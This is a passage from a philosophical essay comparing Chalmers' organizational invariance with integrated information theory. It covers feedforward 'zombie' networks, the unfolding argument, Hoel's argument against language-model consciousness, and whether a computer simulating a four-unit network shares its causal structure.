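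All three networks use the patterns 000, 100 and 010 for states 0, 1 and 2. After that the patterns differ, because the units influence one another in different ways. Someone who saw only the coins, the gate and the number of the current state could not tell the networks apart. They would have to look at single units, ideally by switching one on or off and watching how the others respond.

Albantakis and colleagues analyse each network in state 100. The networks are called Rich, Sparse and Split here, after their results. Rich is a single complex that specifies six of the seven distinctions possible with three units, along with many relations, and its Φ is 21.01 ibits. Sparse is also a single complex, but it has fewer distinctions and relations, and its Φ is 3.64 ibits. In Split, one unit influences the other two but they do not influence it, so the whole network has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero.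 It divides into two complexes, each with a very small Φ-structure.

The ibit treats uncertainty differently from the ordinary bit. A value in ibits is the probability of a particular state, given the system, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of how many times likelier the system makes that state. Suppose a state would otherwise have a probability of 1/4. A system that makes it certain scores 1 × log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 ibits. A system that raises it only to 1/2 scores 1/2 × log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 0.5 ibits, although the logarithm alone gives one bit. A system that spreads its effects over many states scores low because it has little power to bring about any one of them.

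φ<sub>s</sub> depends on how much the least damaging cut lowers the probability of the relevant state. Rich and Sparse are deterministic and both have a φ<sub>s</sub> of 2 ibits, so this cut lowers the probability from 1 to 1/4. Φ can be much larger than φ<sub>s</sub>, and larger than the three bits that three on–off units can store, because it is the sum of the φ values of many overlapping distinctions and relations.

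Integrated information theory therefore implies that Rich and Sparse, though equally irreducible, have different experiences, and that Split contains two minimal subjects instead of one. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) had already shown that small networks with the same overall dynamics can differ in how their subsets of units constrain one another.

Whether the three networks share a functional organization depends on the grain. If you treat each network as one part with eight states, they are isomorphs, because they follow the same rules and have the same effect on the gate. Their different values of Φ prove that they are not isomorphs when each unit is treated as a part, since two networks that matched unit for unit, in corresponding states, would have the same Φ.

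### The same states without feedback

The toy system of two switches and a lamp has a twin that behaves the same way but is wired differently. In the original, switches A and B each move according to the other's last position, so they form a loop. In the twin, switches P and Q replace them. P reverses at every tick, and Q reverses only if P was up just before. The lamp is lit whenever Q is up. If both switches start down, only P is up after one tick, only Q after two, both after three, and neither after four. The lamp is dark for two ticks and lit for two, as before, and the system still cycles through four states.

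But Q never affects P, so removing Q's influence on P changes nothing, and φ<sub>s</sub> is zero. In the original pair, cutting the link from B to A lowers the probability of A's next position from 1 to 1/2, a loss of one ibit.

Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, show when such a replacement is possible. You sort the system's states into blocks so that all the states in a block lead into the same block. If the four states in the circle are W, X, Y and Z, then W and Y form one block, X and Z form the other, and each block leads to the other. Switch P records the block, and Q records which of its two states the system is in. P needs no input from Q, because the current block determines the next one. You can rebuild a system with one-way connections and no additional states whenever its states can be sorted into a nested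 series of such blocks. Many systems don't allow this, but a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes guarantees a one-way version of those too, though it may need more states than the original.

Hanson and Walker call the one-way versions philosophical zombies because they do everything the originals do but, according to integrated information theory, have no experience. Hanson and Walker stress that only the binary labels of the states have changed, as when someone translates a sentence into another language. A measure that depends on labels seems arbitrary, so they propose that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to systems with the same state diagram.

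The objection is not decisive, because each digit here stands for a physical switch and is not only a label. If you jam A or B, the other comes to rest, but if you jam Q, P keeps flipping. No single region of the new system corresponds to B, because "B is up" translates as "exactly one of P and Q is up". Chalmers' requirement of separate physical regions excludes translations like this. Hanson and Walker's criterion amounts to describing every system as a single part, and Chalmers has as much reason to reject it as Tononi does.

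Two networks can differ in φ even when their individual units go through the same states. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* describes two versions of a network of four elements that counts from 0 to 15 in binary. In one version the elements act on one another. In the other, each element follows its own fixed rhythm, with a built-in memory of one to eight time steps. With the right starting conditions, every element goes through the same states at the same moments in both versions. Yet φ is 4 or 0.19 bits in the interacting version, depending on the state, and always zero in the other. The two versions also differ in functional organization, because that includes possible transitions that never occur.

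### Which grain is fine enough

Chalmers' clause allows any grain that fixes behaviour, so Rich, Sparse and Split are isomorphs at such a grain, just as the four-position dial and the two switches were. If the principle holds at every such grain, the three networks have the same experience, if any, and integrated information theory is wrong about them. If it holds only at the grain of single units, it has no consequence for them.

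More generally, if two deterministic machines with finitely many states respond identically to every sequence of inputs, both can be reduced to the same minimal machine, with one part and the same rules. The reduction merges the internal states within each machine that would give the same outputs for all later inputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly finds that a recurrent network, a feedforward replacement and a table listing the output for every input history have the same structure when described only at their boundary with the world. If any grain that determines behaviour is enough, the invariance principle becomes input–output functionalism for all such machines, and Pelczar's workbook has the mind of the person it replaced.

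Choosing a finer grain avoids this result but leaves open how fine the grain should be. Two systems that match at a fine grain also match at every coarser grain obtained by grouping their parts in the same way, so the principle becomes weaker as the grain gets finer. At the level of molecules almost nobody would dispute it, but Dave's silicon copy would no longer count as his isomorph. Chalmers needs a grain in between, and behaviour cannot determine which one, because organization at every grain in that range fixes behaviour.

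The fading argument gives some guidance for brains, since the parts replaced at each step must be small enough to leave the subject's thinking intact. It does not help with tollbooths, which have no beliefs to preserve. Integrated information theory defines a definite grain for every system, the one at which φ<sub>s</sub> is highest, but only someone who accepts the theory has a reason to use that grain. "Fine enough" therefore excludes descriptions that are too coarse but does not specify a grain.

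### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use behavioural twins against every theory that ties consciousness to causal structure, and mainly against integrated information theory and Lamme's recurrent processing theory. Unfolding means replacing a recurrent network with a feedforward one, in which signals only travel forwards, while keeping the input–output function. A strictly feedforward network cannot be a complex. As *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* explains, its input layer has no causes inside the network and its output layer has no effects there. The argument has four premises:

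1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these rest on what people report. In a masking experiment, for instance, an arrow flashes up and a second image follows it so closely that people may miss the arrow. The evidence that they saw it is that they say so, or press a button.
2. For any recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input–output function, and the reverse also holds.
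3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input–output function, unless it measures their brain activity or other inner workings.
4. We cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because the brain basis of consciousness is what we are trying to find.

Suppose that a recurrent brain and its unfolded twin both report seeing the arrow. If supporters of a causal structure theory accept that the twin saw it, their theory is false. If they say the twin saw nothing, no experimental result supports their view over the opposing one, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

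The second premise rests on mathematical results showing that both recurrent and feedforward artificial neural networks can approximate any input–output function as closely as you like, given enough units. Doerig and colleagues also note that engineers have reached superhuman scores in Atari video games with both kinds of network.

Noisy systems can also behave alike, as a small example in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows. The example has four units with states +1 and −1. At each step, every unit takes the product of the other three, and is right with probability 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the unit. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is its state two steps later. The initial states of units 2, 3 and 4 each occur twice in the output and cancel, so the output is the input times four error terms, one per unit, each +1 if the unit is right and −1 if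 it is wrong. The error term of a unit that is right with probability p averages 2p − 1, and the four averages multiply to 0.155. The output therefore equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578.

A feedforward chain, in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, each with a reliability of 0.697, gives the same figure, because 0.394 × 0.394 is also 0.155. The two systems agree exactly from all 16 starting states, yet φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent one and zero for the chain. The agreement covers only one input and one output two steps later, which is a thin notion of behaviour.

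Doerig and colleagues also describe the reverse construction. They insert a recurrent device with a very high φ between two layers of a feedforward network, followed by a feedforward network that undoes the device's effect on the signal. This can make φ arbitrarily high without changing the outputs. They argue that, with a carefully chosen device, one could even build a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it experiences the smell of ham.

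### What unfolding costs

The simplest way to unfold a network is to make one copy of it for every time step. Each copy receives the input for its own step and passes its state to the next copy. The unfolded network needs more units, but its output arrives after the same number of steps. According to *Time consciousness*, the two systems differ in how they produce their output, not when.

At one step per second, a loop-free version of the three-unit tollbooth needs 3 × 3,600 = 10,800 units to run for an hour. To run longer, it needs more copies of the three units, because a network without loops has no other way to keep its count. *Consciousness* (2014) therefore limits the equivalence to computations with a maximum number of time steps. The pair P and Q does not have this limit because each switch holds its own position from one tick to the next, which a strictly feedforward unit cannot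 do.

*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unfolding a network the size of the human brain for a few hundred milliseconds may take "supra-astronomical resources". Copying the network for each time step does not seem to require that much. If we treat each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons as a simple unit that updates every millisecond, unfolding 300 milliseconds takes 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> units, or about 300 brains' worth. Real neurons are more complicated, so the true figure would be higher. A table with an entry for each possible input history would, however, need supra-astronomical resources. With only 1,000 on–off input lines, 300 steps would require 2<sup>300,000</sup> entries, a number with about 90,000 digits.

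Doerig and colleagues accept that nobody will build an unfolded brain, but say their argument requires unfolding only a small part of one. Surgeons could, in principle, replace the recurrent areas that process sound with a feedforward implant that produces the same output spikes from the same input spikes. The rest of the brain would work as before, and the patient would still say that she enjoys the sound of drizzle.

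The two sides can agree about ordinary cases because space in the skull is limited and recurrent networks usually do the same job with fewer neurons. Doerig and colleagues therefore expect φ to track wakefulness in humans as a contingent fact, and they think measures derived from it may be useful for detecting consciousness in patients. Defenders of the theory treat behaviour as a good first guess about consciousness in creatures that evolved. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, reviews computer simulations in which the integrated information of simple agents rises over the generations when they face biological constraints in a sufficiently complex environment.

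### Replies and a rejoinder

Albantakis notes that Usher, Tsuchiya and colleagues, and Negro have challenged the unfolding argument on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds. The practical worry is that the equivalence is limited. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, researchers have demonstrated it only for systems that start from the same conditions and run under the same circumstances. An unfolded network tends to diverge from the original if you interfere with it, and it cannot repair itself.

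Doerig and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that an electrode or a magnetic pulse is another input, so an unfolded network can reproduce its effects. This is true for any list of stimulation sites fixed beforehand. But the unfolded network produces those effects by other means, and an experimenter who can interfere with any part she finds inside will soon discover the difference, as with P and Q. The mathematics doesn't make the two networks indistinguishable unless the tests are restricted to behaviour.

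The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about brain activity. We cannot reasonably assume from the start which brain processes are conscious, but measurements of the brain can still help test a theory. Researchers can use a theory to predict from someone's brain what she is experiencing, then compare the prediction with her report. Albantakis mentions two predictions of integrated information theory that could fail in this way. Neurons that are silent but able to fire should contribute to experience, and a change in the connections within the main complex should change experience even if activity stays the same. Failed predictions could count against the theory in humans, whatever we think about unfolded brains. Successful ones would be less informative, because a defender of a rival theory could still say that the connections matter only for the processing they support.

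An unfolded brain is a counterexample only if we should trust its reports as much as a person's, and Albantakis denies that we should. In her view, healthy adults know from their own experience that their reports are true, and the unfolded brain would lack this validation. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that science depends on measurement, and that we can measure first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They add that if consciousness can come and go while every report stays the same, it has no causal power and we cannot trust reports about it. Integrated information theory takes its axioms from such reports, so accepting the theory would undermine the evidence for its own axioms.

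The charge that consciousness would have no causal power seems too quick. A quartz clock and a pendulum clock can show the same time, but the pendulum still regulates the clock that has one. Likewise, if an experience is identical to a brain's causal structure, it helps produce that brain's report, even though a different structure could produce the same report. The worry about trust is harder to answer. The unfolded twin would affirm the axioms as confidently as we do, so our confidence cannot show that we are right. In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) raise a related doubt that does not depend on testing. They ask what a description of internal structure explains if it is independent of the mechanisms that generate behaviour.

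Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, restates a more general argument that he developed with Johannes Kleiner. To test a theory of consciousness, you compare what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what you infer from the system's reports and behaviour. If you can always swap in another system that gives the same reports but changes the prediction, nearly all of the theory's predictions will conflict with the inferences, and you can call the theory false before doing any experiment. If the prediction can never differ from the inference, because both depend on behaviour, then no result could count against the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial.

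Hoel argues that this problem applies to theories about programs as well as theories about wiring. For every computable function there is a shortest program that computes it. If a theory treats that program differently from the one a system runs, swapping the programs produces a mismatch between the theory's prediction and what we infer from the system's behavior. If it treats all the programs alike, it depends only on the function and is trivial. Few theories of consciousness avoid both problems. This could be bad news for consciousness science, but it could equally mean that the standard is too strict.

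### How much of this applies to Chalmers

Doerig and colleagues believe that their argument spares functionalist theories such as global workspace theory. They sketch a feedforward workspace that broadcasts without feedback, in which each layer copies its contents to the next so that other processes can consult the information at any step. But broadcasting is an internal process. If a table of outputs replaces the network, the reports stay the same and the broadcasting disappears, unless someone can answer Albantakis's question about what behaviour would show that a table contains a workspace. If it does disappear, a theory that requires broadcasting is as exposed to the argument as one that requires feedback. Only theories on which behaviour is enough for consciousness are clearly safe from it.

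*When philosophical nuance matters* attributes the disagreement to the level of detail at which each side describes function. It holds that integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory may be compatible with functionalism. On this account, the unfolding argument assumes a coarse description under which the twin networks are the same, while the theories it targets use a finer one under which they differ.

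Chalmers also uses the finer grain. But his invariance principle is harder to refute than integrated information theory because it covers only isomorphs. An unfolded brain is not an isomorph of the original at the grain of neurons, so the principle makes no prediction about it. Integrated information theory gives necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness, so its defenders have to say that the unfolded brain is unconscious. They also have to say that someone could in principle build such an unconscious behavioral duplicate in our world, whereas Chalmers treats zombies as conceivable but naturally impossible.

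The protection comes partly from claiming less. Anyone who adds that a lookup table or an unfolded brain lacks experience because it has the wrong organization needs the same kind of evidence as Tononi does. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* holds that unfolding defeats causal structure theories that depend only on what a system actually does, but not theories that depend on how the system would respond if someone intervened on its parts. Chalmers' account of organization and Tononi's account of cause–effect power are both of the second kind, so both could use this defense. It establishes a real difference between the two networks, but it does not show that the difference matters for experience.

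The implant is a more awkward case for Chalmers. The patient has kept most of her brain, reasons normally, and praises the sound of the rain. If the feedforward implant had taken away her hearing, she would be in Joe's position, which Chalmers does not find believable. By his reasoning her hearing should survive, although the implant does not copy the tissue neuron by neuron. This suggests the relevant grain may sometimes be coarser than neurons, which brings him closer to Doerig and colleagues than his preference for many parts would imply. A defender of integrated information theory has to allow that her experience may have changed without her being able to tell.

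### Lookup tables and language models

Hoel uses substitution to argue that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are not conscious. He limits the claim to a baseline model whose connections no longer change once it is in use, such as the original GPT-4 without additional components. The approximation results imply that a network with a single, very wide hidden layer can match the model's responses as closely as you like. A lookup table that lists the response to each possible input can in turn match that network.

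Hoel begins with the table, which has no dynamics, no memory and no flow of information between parts. A theory could call it conscious only because of its input–output function, and such a theory would be trivial. Hoel assumes that trivial theories are false, so he infers that the table is not conscious. A theory that counts the language model as conscious must then rely on something that the model has and the table lacks, such as its many layers or the way it compresses the function. But all of these can vary while the responses stay the same, so any theory that relies on one of them will produce mismatches. Hoel concludes that no testable and non-trivial theory could count the model as conscious.

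He thinks that humans escape the argument because they never stop learning. A network with fixed connections cannot replace one whose connections keep changing, so a theory that ties consciousness to continual learning can avoid both mismatches and triviality. A language model that kept learning after its release might then escape the argument too.

Hoel concludes that the table is not conscious, which creates a problem for the next step of his argument. If he is right, inferring consciousness from the table's responses is a mistake, and a theory on which the table is not conscious is correct about it. Hoel still counts the mismatch between the theory and that inference against the theory, because his framework allows only responses as evidence. Someone who thinks organization or causal structure matters will reject that restriction, just as they reject Doerig and colleagues' premise about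 brain activity.

The exemption for humans is also doubtful. The workbook in Pelczar's example has instructions for every possible history of sensory states, so it would also reproduce whatever a person says and does as a result of learning. Such a table would list whole conversations for a language model and whole lives for a person. Hoel suggests that a human's input–output function may not be well defined, and that some feature of the brain may rule out such substitutes, but he does not rely on this. Unless something excludes the table of whole lives, the argument seems to apply to humans too, and most people will take their own consciousness as a reason to doubt the framework.

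Integrated information theory leads more directly to the same conclusion about language models. Hoel cites a proof that transformers, the type of network these models use, are feedforward and have no integrated information. That proof concerns the network as a diagram of connections, but Tononi and his colleagues apply their measure to physical units, and the wiring of the chips that run a language model need not resemble the diagram.

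## A four-unit network and the computer that simulates it

A computer can simulate a network even if its own circuits are connected in a completely different pattern. Chalmers holds that a computer running a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain has the brain's causal topology, and therefore its experiences. Tononi and his colleagues hold that the computer's causal structure is nothing like a brain's, and that the machine would break up into many small fragments, each with at most very little experience. Both sides are talking about physical causes and effects inside the machine, not what its outputs mean to its users, but they disagree about which physical things count as the machine's parts.

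### What it takes to run a computation

Computer scientists often describe a computation as a finite-state automaton, a list of states with rules that give the next state for each present state and input. The states have no internal structure. The motor-driven dial, with its positions W, X, Y and Z, is one example. Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that this format captures too little of a system's organization, and he uses a combinatorial-state automaton instead. Its overall state is a list of values, one for each part, and each part has its own rule that gives its next value from the present list and the inputs. The switches A and B fit this format, with one rule setting A to B's present position and another setting B to the opposite of A's present position.

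The formats differ more as systems get larger. A system of 20 on–off parts has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, overall states. A finite-state automaton lists them all as unrelated items, whereas the combinatorial version has 20 rules, which show which parts affect each other.

On Chalmers' account, a physical system implements a combinatorial-state automaton if you can divide it into parts and pair each part's physical states with values in the automaton, so that every possible combination of states reliably causes the next combination the automaton's rules require. The parts must occupy separate regions, and the causal requirement covers even combinations that never occur. The definition does not restrict how one part affects another, so the effect can travel through a wire or a long chain of other components, as long as it is reliable.

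### Why a rock does not run every program

Chalmers needs all these conditions to answer the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. If Putnam is right, and if running the right computation is enough for consciousness, then rocks are conscious in every possible way.

Suppose you want a rock to implement the dial's cycle from W to X to Y to Z and back. Over eight seconds, heat and air keep altering the rock slightly, so it passes through eight different physical states. You define "W" as the rock's first or fifth state, "X" as its second or sixth, "Y" as its third or seventh, and "Z" as its fourth or eighth. Under these definitions, the rock has gone round the cycle twice. This works for any sequence because you choose the definitions after seeing what the rock did.

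The usual reply is that a computation also involves what would have happened under other conditions. Chalmers gives this reply about a wall whose molecules happen to pass through the right states. Campero and colleagues point out that a device that turns 3 and 3 into 9 once does not multiply unless it would also have given the right answer for other numbers.

Chalmers later showed that this reply isn't enough by itself. Suppose the rock has a clock inside and a dial on its surface that can be set to any of the four letters. Each combination of dial setting and clock reading counts as the state the automaton would reach if it started in the state on the dial and ran for that many ticks. If the dial is at X and the clock reads 2, for example, the rock counts as being in Z. Every possible starting state leads to the right successors, although the dial never moves and the clock only ticks. An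 automaton with inputs also needs a record of the inputs received so far, but many simple devices could keep one.

The requirement of separate parts rules out this version. To implement the two switches, the rock must have one region that is A and another that is B, and A must respond to B. In the rock with a clock and a dial, "A is up" and "B is up" are both facts about the same clock and dial, so you can't change one alone. If you gave each region its own clock and dial, turning B's dial would have no effect on A's region, though it should. You would have to connect the regions so that each responded to the other's state, and the rock would then really have the switches' organization.

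Campero and colleagues describe an objection by the philosopher Colin Klein to appealing to what would have happened. Klein argues that computation depends on what a system could have done, whereas experience presumably depends only on what actually happens in it. Anaesthetics seem to work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have become active, not ones that would have stayed idle anyway. Tim Maudlin made a related point in 1989 with an imaginary machine that goes through one run of a program by trivial means. The machine is attached to other machinery that would take over if it were ever in a different state. This extra machinery gives the machine the right counterfactual behaviour but does nothing during the run.

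If the whole assembly counts as implementing the program, Chalmers must accept that attaching idle machinery can create an experience. This is hard to reconcile with the dancing argument, in which he assumes that an idle backup circuit makes no difference to Dave. He can reply that Dave's backup takes over only when someone flips a switch, whereas Maudlin's machinery responds to the machine's own state. Integrated information theory faces the same objection, because it also counts units that are silent but able to fire.

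### From neurons to memory cells

Chalmers' conclusion about simulated brains follows from his definition. A neuron-by-neuron simulation stores a value for each neuron and calculates each new value from the stored values of the neurons that connect to it. The stored values are physical voltages in particular circuits, and changing one of them changes what the others become. If each neuron's value has its own region of the computer, and if the right transitions would occur from every possible combination of values, the computer implements the brain's combinatorial-state automaton and therefore has the brain's functional organization at the level of neurons.

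Chalmers does not claim the same for every program that makes a computer behave like a person. A program without a separate variable for each neuron might produce the same conversation but have a different organization. He also does not claim that a computer acquires every property of what it simulates. Simulating a hurricane doesn't make a computer windy, because wind is not an organizational invariant.

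In *Consciousness* (2014), discussed earlier, Tononi and Koch use a similar comparison to argue against simulated minds. They say that a simulated giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, and a simulated brain likewise has no experience. The comparison with mass adds little to their argument. Copying a star's organization doesn't copy its mass, but Tononi and Koch identify consciousness with a kind of causal structure, and they and Chalmers disagree about whether a simulation copies causal structure. Tononi and Koch do accept that the physical computer is as real as a brain. They say we should analyse its actual components, such as transistors, and in 2014 they expected it to break up into many small complexes, because each component in a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few.

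### The network and its simulator

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, replaced this expectation with a worked example. They took a network of four on–off units, called P, Q, R and S, and designed a small computer that simulates it. Both systems are simple enough to analyse with the theory's mathematics, at least at the finest grain. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) describe how the computer works in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*.

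The computer has 117 units and a stored program. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated state of the network, and other registers hold its transition rules. A complete rule table for four on–off units has 64 entries, four for each of the 16 possible present states. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects which of several signals to pass on, combines the present state with the rules to produce the next state. Buffer units store the result until a clock signal lets the data registers load it. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the network, and the data registers keep the same state in the meantime. The data registers go through the same states as the network for as long as both run.

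The network forms a single complex with many distinctions and relations. Its Φ is reportedly 391.25 ibits, which is high for such a small system but less surprising given how many terms can contribute to it. Four units form 15 non-empty subsets, so they can specify up to 15 distinctions, and 15 distinctions allow up to 2<sup>15</sup> − 1, or 32,767, relations.

The computer as a whole has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of at most 6. In the theory, separate complexes are separate subjects, so their values cannot be added together, and even their sum would be at most 144. The result does not depend on which state the systems are in.

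One reason φ<sub>s</sub> is zero in any machine of this design is that the clock drives the registers, but the registers normally don't affect the clock. If you divide the machine into the clock and everything else, cutting the influence of everything else on the clock changes nothing, and one such cut is enough to make φ<sub>s</sub> zero.

A smaller set of units without the clock could still have been a large complex. Marshall and colleagues attribute the absence of such a complex to bottlenecks, which are components that many causal interactions have to pass through. If one half of a machine can affect the other only through a single on–off unit, for example, cutting the connection at that unit separates the halves completely but loses little, because the unit can carry only one of two values at each update. Bottlenecks also make such a machine easier to analyse, because they allow shortcuts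 in the calculation.

Findlay and colleagues then reprogrammed the computer to simulate another four-unit network, whose units follow Rule 110. Each unit looks at itself and its two neighbours, and it switches on for the next step unless all three are on, all three are off, or only its left neighbour is on. An unlimited row of such units can carry out any computation. The second network's cause–effect structure is very different from the first one's. The computer simulates both networks perfectly, but its fragments have much the same structures in both cases, because those structures depend mostly on how the machine is built.

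These calculations assume the theory, so they cannot show that it is right about the computer. If you accept the theory, they show that a system can go through the same sequence of states as a conscious system without sharing its experience. Marshall and colleagues extend this conclusion to much larger machines, because you can enlarge the same design until it can simulate any target and the bottlenecks remain. This extension depends on the architecture staying the same, and a modern processor contains far more than this miniature design. Findlay and colleagues are more cautious about a simulated brain, saying only that a computer could "possibly" simulate our neurons without replicating our experience.

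### Treating groups of units as parts

One could object that 117 tiny units are the wrong level for describing the computer's organization, just as atoms are the wrong level for describing a brain's. Integrated information theory allows for this, because its exclusion rule compares candidate systems at every grain, including those whose units are groups of smaller units.

*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* describes two ways to form such groups. Coarse-graining averages over many elements that do the same job. Black-boxing combines elements with different jobs into one unit and describes it only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. A neuron is the standard example of a black box. Its synapses, cell body and axon hillock, the region where spikes start, do different things, but viewed from outside, the neuron receives spikes and either fires or doesn't.

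Black-boxing seems to offer a simple way to find the network inside the computer. You build four large units around the registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′, and look at them only once every eight updates. Each combination of their states then leads to the same next combination as in the network. The theory calculates φ<sub>s</sub> and Φ from a system's present state and transition probabilities, which are the same here as in the network. So if the four large units were acceptable, they would have the network's entire Φ-structure, including its Φ of 391.25. They would also be conscious, unless some overlapping set of units had a higher φ<sub>s</sub>.

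The theory excludes this description with further rules about which groups can be units. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) allows the units of a complex to be large and update slowly, as long as they satisfy the theory's postulates themselves. In particular, each unit must be maximally irreducible, which means roughly that it holds together as a whole more strongly than the alternatives that overlap it. Units cannot share components. Anything outside the candidate system is a background condition, which the analysis holds fixed in its present state. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives the method for calculating φ<sub>s</sub> when some units are groups. The method sets the grain of each unit to maximize the φ<sub>s</sub> of the whole system.

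These rules make the multiplexer hard to place. If you leave it outside the four large units, it becomes a fixed background condition, and P′ can no longer affect Q′ through it. If you assign it to the unit around P′, any influence of R′ on S′ has to pass through the P′ unit, which doesn't happen in the four-unit network. You can't assign it to all four, because they would then overlap. Combining everything into one unit avoids these problems, but that unit can't have the four-unit network's causal structure.

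The groups also have to be irreducible, and a group made up of a register, a buffer and some other convenient circuits might not be. Marshall and colleagues give two reasons why larger units fail. The units that the theory counts as genuine in the computer do not match the simulation's variables, and the bottlenecks prevent a complex with high Φ at larger grains too. There are far too many ways to group 117 units to check each one, so the argument has to rely on general features like these.

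Marshall and colleagues defend the strict rules by arguing that something with unified causal power of its own cannot consist of components that lack such power. This is plausible if you agree with them that to exist physically is to have cause–effect power. Someone who doesn't share that view will wonder why a whole cannot have a kind of unity that its parts lack, since many wholes have properties that their parts don't.

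The rule also applies to brains. If signals inside a neuron travelled only one way, from the synapses through the cell body to the axon, the neuron would be reducible and could not be a unit. Real neurons have some internal feedback, since spikes also travel back into the dendrites. But neurons must be irreducible by a sufficient margin, or else the brain's complex must have units of some other size. Either is possible, and the theory's supporters have so far mostly assumed, not shown, that a brain has suitable units.

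### Chalmers' question

In a post that Campero and colleagues discuss, Chalmers asked why a von Neumann machine cannot be conscious according to integrated information theory. A von Neumann machine is a conventional computer, whose processor fetches instructions and data from memory and writes results back. The theory describes a system's causal structure as a probabilistic automaton, a set of units with probabilities for their next states. Some of these automata have a high Φ, and a von Neumann machine can implement any of them. Since the theory requires us to consider every level of abstraction and pick the one with the most integration, it seems that the machine should have the high Φ of the automaton it implements.

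Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every level, because underlying components such as the serial processor carry all the influences between the virtual units. This answer is incomplete, because a spike in one neuron also affects another only through chemicals that cross a synapse, and nobody concludes that the neurons don't affect each other. The difference must come from the rule that units can't overlap, together with the fact that each synapse belongs to a particular connection while the same processor serves every connection in the simulation.

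Chalmers' question therefore has an answer within the theory. The machine implements the automaton in his sense, but under the theory an implementation counts only if its parts are acceptable units. The dispute thus depends mostly on the rule about units. Without that rule, there would be a complex wherever some grouping of a machine's parts reproduced the right transitions, and the theory would match Chalmers' view of many computers.

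*From cacophony to hierarchy* offers another way to describe the disagreement, by separating levels that include behaviour, computation and intrinsic causal structure, among others. On this scheme, a defender of integrated information theory can say that the network and the computer are equivalent only in behaviour. That seems to understate how much they share. A lookup table could match the network's outputs without having anything that corresponded to Q, but the computer has a register for Q. The register holds the right value at every step, and forcing it to a different value changes what the other registers do next. Whether the computer and the network also share a causal topology depends on whether any of their differences should matter.

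### One processor for every connection

You can compare the two systems by intervening on them. If you hold P on in the network and Q depends on P, Q responds one step later. If you hold P′ on in the computer, Q′ responds the same way eight updates later. When described as four parts that change in steps of eight updates, the computer has the same dependences as the network.

The two systems respond differently to damage between their parts. In the network, you can cut the link from P to Q and leave all the others working. The computer has no separate link from P′ to Q′, so to disconnect only those two you would have to change the stored rules. A fault in the multiplexer could disturb every dependence at once. The computer's causal topology therefore differs from the network's if all 117 units count as parts, but not if only the four registers do.

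Chalmers can reply that the brain also has shared components on which every interaction depends. If its blood supply fails, all its neurons stop affecting one another. But the blood supply only makes the interactions possible. It does not carry one neuron's present state to another, the way the multiplexer carries the state of P′ to Q′. A closer comparison is the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays some of the signals between areas of the cortex, though it is a far less extreme case of a shared route than the multiplexer.

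So the difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. Integrated information theory has a principled way of measuring it, since a narrower shared route means a lower φ<sub>s</sub>. Chalmers' definition leaves it out. A definition of causal topology should arguably reflect whether parts affect one another separately or all through one component. That alone doesn't show that the route matters for experience, and the network's behaviour gives no evidence either way.

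### Links that a program sets

A program loaded into the computer is a physical state of the machine. The voltages in the registers that hold it determine how the data registers affect one another through the multiplexer. The computer's links are therefore physical, like the network's, even though you change the computer's rules by loading a different program and the network's by replacing or reconnecting units.

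Brains do not fit neatly on one side of this distinction. Learning changes the strength of synapses, so the pattern of influence between neurons depends on physical states that change over time. There are also chips, called field-programmable gate arrays, whose connections depend on stored settings. With suitable settings, one of these chips could contain a separate circuit for each of P, Q, R and S, with its own lines to the others, and no central processor would carry all the links.

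Integrated information theory gives no grounds for treating such links as unreal, because it assesses how units respond in their current conditions, whatever set those conditions up. The computer falls short because its program controls a shared multiplexer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) holds that a conventional computer would break up into parts with no meaningful causal structure whatever software it ran, but that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The theory therefore rules out consciousness in the conventional computer because of its wiring, not because of its material or because it has a program.

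Marshall and colleagues want to analyse neuromorphic computers next. These machines have many simple processing units that work in parallel, more like neurons, and their lack of bottlenecks makes the calculations much harder. Such a machine might have very little causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the network it simulates, or one that matches the network. So even if the theory were true, hardware modelled on the brain might not have the brain's experience.

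### Who chooses the mapping

Critics of machine consciousness often say that a computer runs a particular program only because someone interprets its states in a certain way. Campero and colleagues discuss a device with two inputs that outputs five volts when both inputs are at five volts, and zero otherwise. It computes AND if five volts means "true" and OR if five volts means "false", so the voltages don't determine which function it computes.

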